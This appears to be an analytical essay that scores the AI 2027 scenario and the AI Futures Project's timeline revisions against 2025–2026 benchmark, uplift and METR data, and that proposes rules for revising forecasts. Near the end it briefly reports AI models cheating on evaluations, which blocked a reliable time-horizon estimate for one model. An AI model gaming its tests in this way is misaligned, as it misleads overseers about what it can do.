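- OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. The scenario had a company reaching that level in June.
- The 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve the authors had published.

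The first result depends heavily on the starting score. One commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) said the best score was about 64% when AI 2027 came out. With that starting score, AI would have made about half of the predicted progress instead of a fifth.

Another commenter in the thread took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential model, because the published graph showed four hours by the end of 2025. The grade of 1.04 only seems to contradict this because it uses a different curve and adjusts for METR's newer tasks. Although 1.04 is the fairer score for the model, readers in April 2025 could see only the graph, so what the authors told the public is more fairly scored at 0.66.

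The average also depends on how the authors grouped the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Because the authors consider computing power less informative than direct measures of ability, they averaged within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%. That is reasonable, and they reported both results.

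The estimated speed-up from AI tools got a pace of just 17%. Lifland explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this mostly reflects a lower estimate of the starting speed-up. The original estimate predates METR's trial, which found that AI slowed developers down. AI Futures Project's current estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Suppose a forecaster expects a rise from 1.1 to 1.3, then learns that the true rise was from 1.0 to 1.1. The speed-up grew, but the pace measured from the original starting value is zero. A fairer method would grade the starting value and the growth separately.

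In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging, and used about 75% in its forecasts. Progress may have sped up, but the project had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the weak SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Grading the August data by the February rules would show how much of the rise came from faster progress.

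To get a date, the forecasters divide the scenario's waiting time by the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. Their dates fit a wait of about 20 months from April 2025 to an Automated Coder. At a pace of 75%, the wait grows to 27 months and ends in mid-2027. At 60%, it grows to 33 months and ends in early 2028. This method assumes that progress will follow the scenario's trajectory, only at a different speed. Most of AI 2027's acceleration comes after AI has automated much of AI research, and grades for 2025 barely test that part. In February, the forecasters also adjusted for slower expected growth in computing power and staff, which moved the scenario's takeoff (the period from full coding automation to superintelligence) to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

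### What forecasters got wrong in other directions

Forecasters in the AI 2025 survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. A single average would hide that they were too optimistic about one measure and too pessimistic about the other.

A wrong short-term forecast doesn't always justify changing a long-range one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much in response to having overestimated benchmark scores. Two people can expect the same scores and still give very different dates for human-level AI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real work. A lower score than expected should change that person's date less.

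### Results from November 2026

AI 2027 predicted a 1.9-fold speed-up by the end of 2026. The first outside evidence on that prediction is METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty.

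The two 1.9 figures match partly by coincidence, because one measures the speed of all progress and the other is AI 2027's prediction for software research alone. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is a little below the prediction. But if half of the earlier progress came from growing computing power, which AI did not speed up, software research would have to be 2.4 times as fast to produce the same overall result, which is above the prediction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi judges that progress is several months ahead of the scenario.

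METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Still, the result counts against some slower forecasts. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose views the AI Futures Project uses in its estimates, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

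Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found fast progress that is also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that growth on some capabilities remained exponential, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

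Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI. The company's 80% horizon on its own real work grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would imply. This gives forecasters a reason to expect that replacing engineers will require a longer horizon on METR's tasks than they had assumed. It doesn't show that the forecasts of METR's measure were wrong, because the tasks are different.

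Forecasters who want their forecasts scored at the end of 2026 will need to say which tasks count and how to treat cheating attempts like those that prevented a reliable time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) thinks the prompts used in a test can change how often an AI cheats.

### Four revisions by the AI Futures Project

The group behind AI 2027 has revised its forecasts several times and explained most of the changes. The table gives the main ones.

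| Revision | What the group was forecasting | Change in date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in 2025 | Superhuman coder, time-horizon model, Lifland's settings | August 2027 to November 2029 | Errors and structure |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation, new model | Three to five years later | Structure |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Data and judgement |
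| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Lifland | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Data and judgement |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Structure and judgement |

The 2025 corrections added 27 months. According to the AI Futures Project, fixing the bug in research speeds added nine of them, and other improvements added most of the rest. Almost none of this change reflected new information about AI.

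The forecasters' overall views moved less than their models did. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, because of the corrections and METR's slowdown trial, and then to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the new model. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

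Several newspapers misreported this change because they compared the group's old most likely year with its new median. The most likely year is the peak of the distribution, while the median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. When a forecaster thinks AGI might take decades, the median is usually later than the peak, so comparing the two can make a forecast seem to have moved back by years when it hasn't changed. Some articles also attributed a website's default date to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's settings.

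### Data, structure and judgement in the 2026 revisions

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they switched to METR's newer tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

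Lifland's reply to a reader helps separate these effects. In the AI Futures Project model, Kokotajlo's date moves from June to October 2028 if the doubling time is 4.5 months instead of 4. Raising the required horizon from one year to Lifland's 125 years moves it on to December 2029. If the first effect scales in proportion, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brought Kokotajlo's date forward by about a year. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one skips 1.6 of the seven doublings between one year and 125, which brings the date forward by roughly four months. Together, these two changes account for most of his revision.

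The change in doubling time was based partly on data, because METR's new tasks and models gave a faster trend, and partly on judgement about whether that trend would last. The change in the required horizon was based on judgement. Opus 4.6 may have shown that an AI with a 12-hour horizon is more useful than Kokotajlo had thought, which would be a good reason to lower the requirement. But it may also have seemed impressive because its true horizon was longer than 12 hours, in which case he should have raised his estimate of the present horizon instead of lowering the required one.

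The August update added two ways to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the results for different values of present uplift.

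| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The first value is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and the last two are the ends of the range that METR found in a study it considers biased downwards. This method avoids guessing d, but the date still varies by two and a half years depending on a number that nobody has measured well. The doubling time is also uncertain, because the surveys suggest a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months only by comparing the median for a group of heavy users with a geometric mean from a later survey. METR has since called similar answers from Anthropic's staff very weak evidence.

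Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates. But the same people set the inputs for all three, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift settings, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

The group also clarified in August that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some members had already assumed this, while others hadn't thought much about it. Part of any shift in the dates between April and August may therefore come from a change in the question. The condition also makes the forecast harder to score, because if an Automated Coder arrives late, forecasters will first have to agree on whether anyone slowed development.

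### A rule for revising a forecast

Forecasters can decide before seeing a result how much it should change their forecast. Suppose someone thinks horizons are equally likely to double every 4 months (3 doublings a year) or every 7 months (1.7 doublings a year). If noise and yearly shocks have a combined standard deviation of one doubling, Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities after one year.

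| Doublings observed | Chance that the faster trend is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 90% |

If only the faster trend would reach a given threshold by 2030, these probabilities are also the chances of reaching it by then. Publishing such a table in advance stops the forecaster from treating a fast year as decisive and a slow one as noise. If the result lies far outside the table, both trends may be wrong, and the forecaster should reconsider the model.

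When the result arrives, the forecaster should score the old version first, then rerun it with only the new data added. The forecaster can then change the structure, followed by the judgements, one change at a time, and report the predicted date after each. The order of the changes affects how much each one seems to contribute, so the forecaster should state it. The forecaster also has to keep the old code, inputs and graphs available throughout. The AI Futures Project could give both 1.04 and 0.66 as grades for its horizon forecast because it still had both curves.

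A long record also shows whether a forecaster reacts too slowly. If a forecaster uses evidence well, others shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, which suggests he was slow to adjust to faster progress. His median then moved later twice before moving earlier again. Medians can drift somewhat even when a forecaster makes no mistake, so a record of probabilities for fixed dates would be a better test.

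As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had not published a timelines update since August. Kokotajlo's August settings imply that AI will make programmers at leading companies three times as fast by mid-January 2027. A randomized trial at one of those companies could test those settings before he changes them again.
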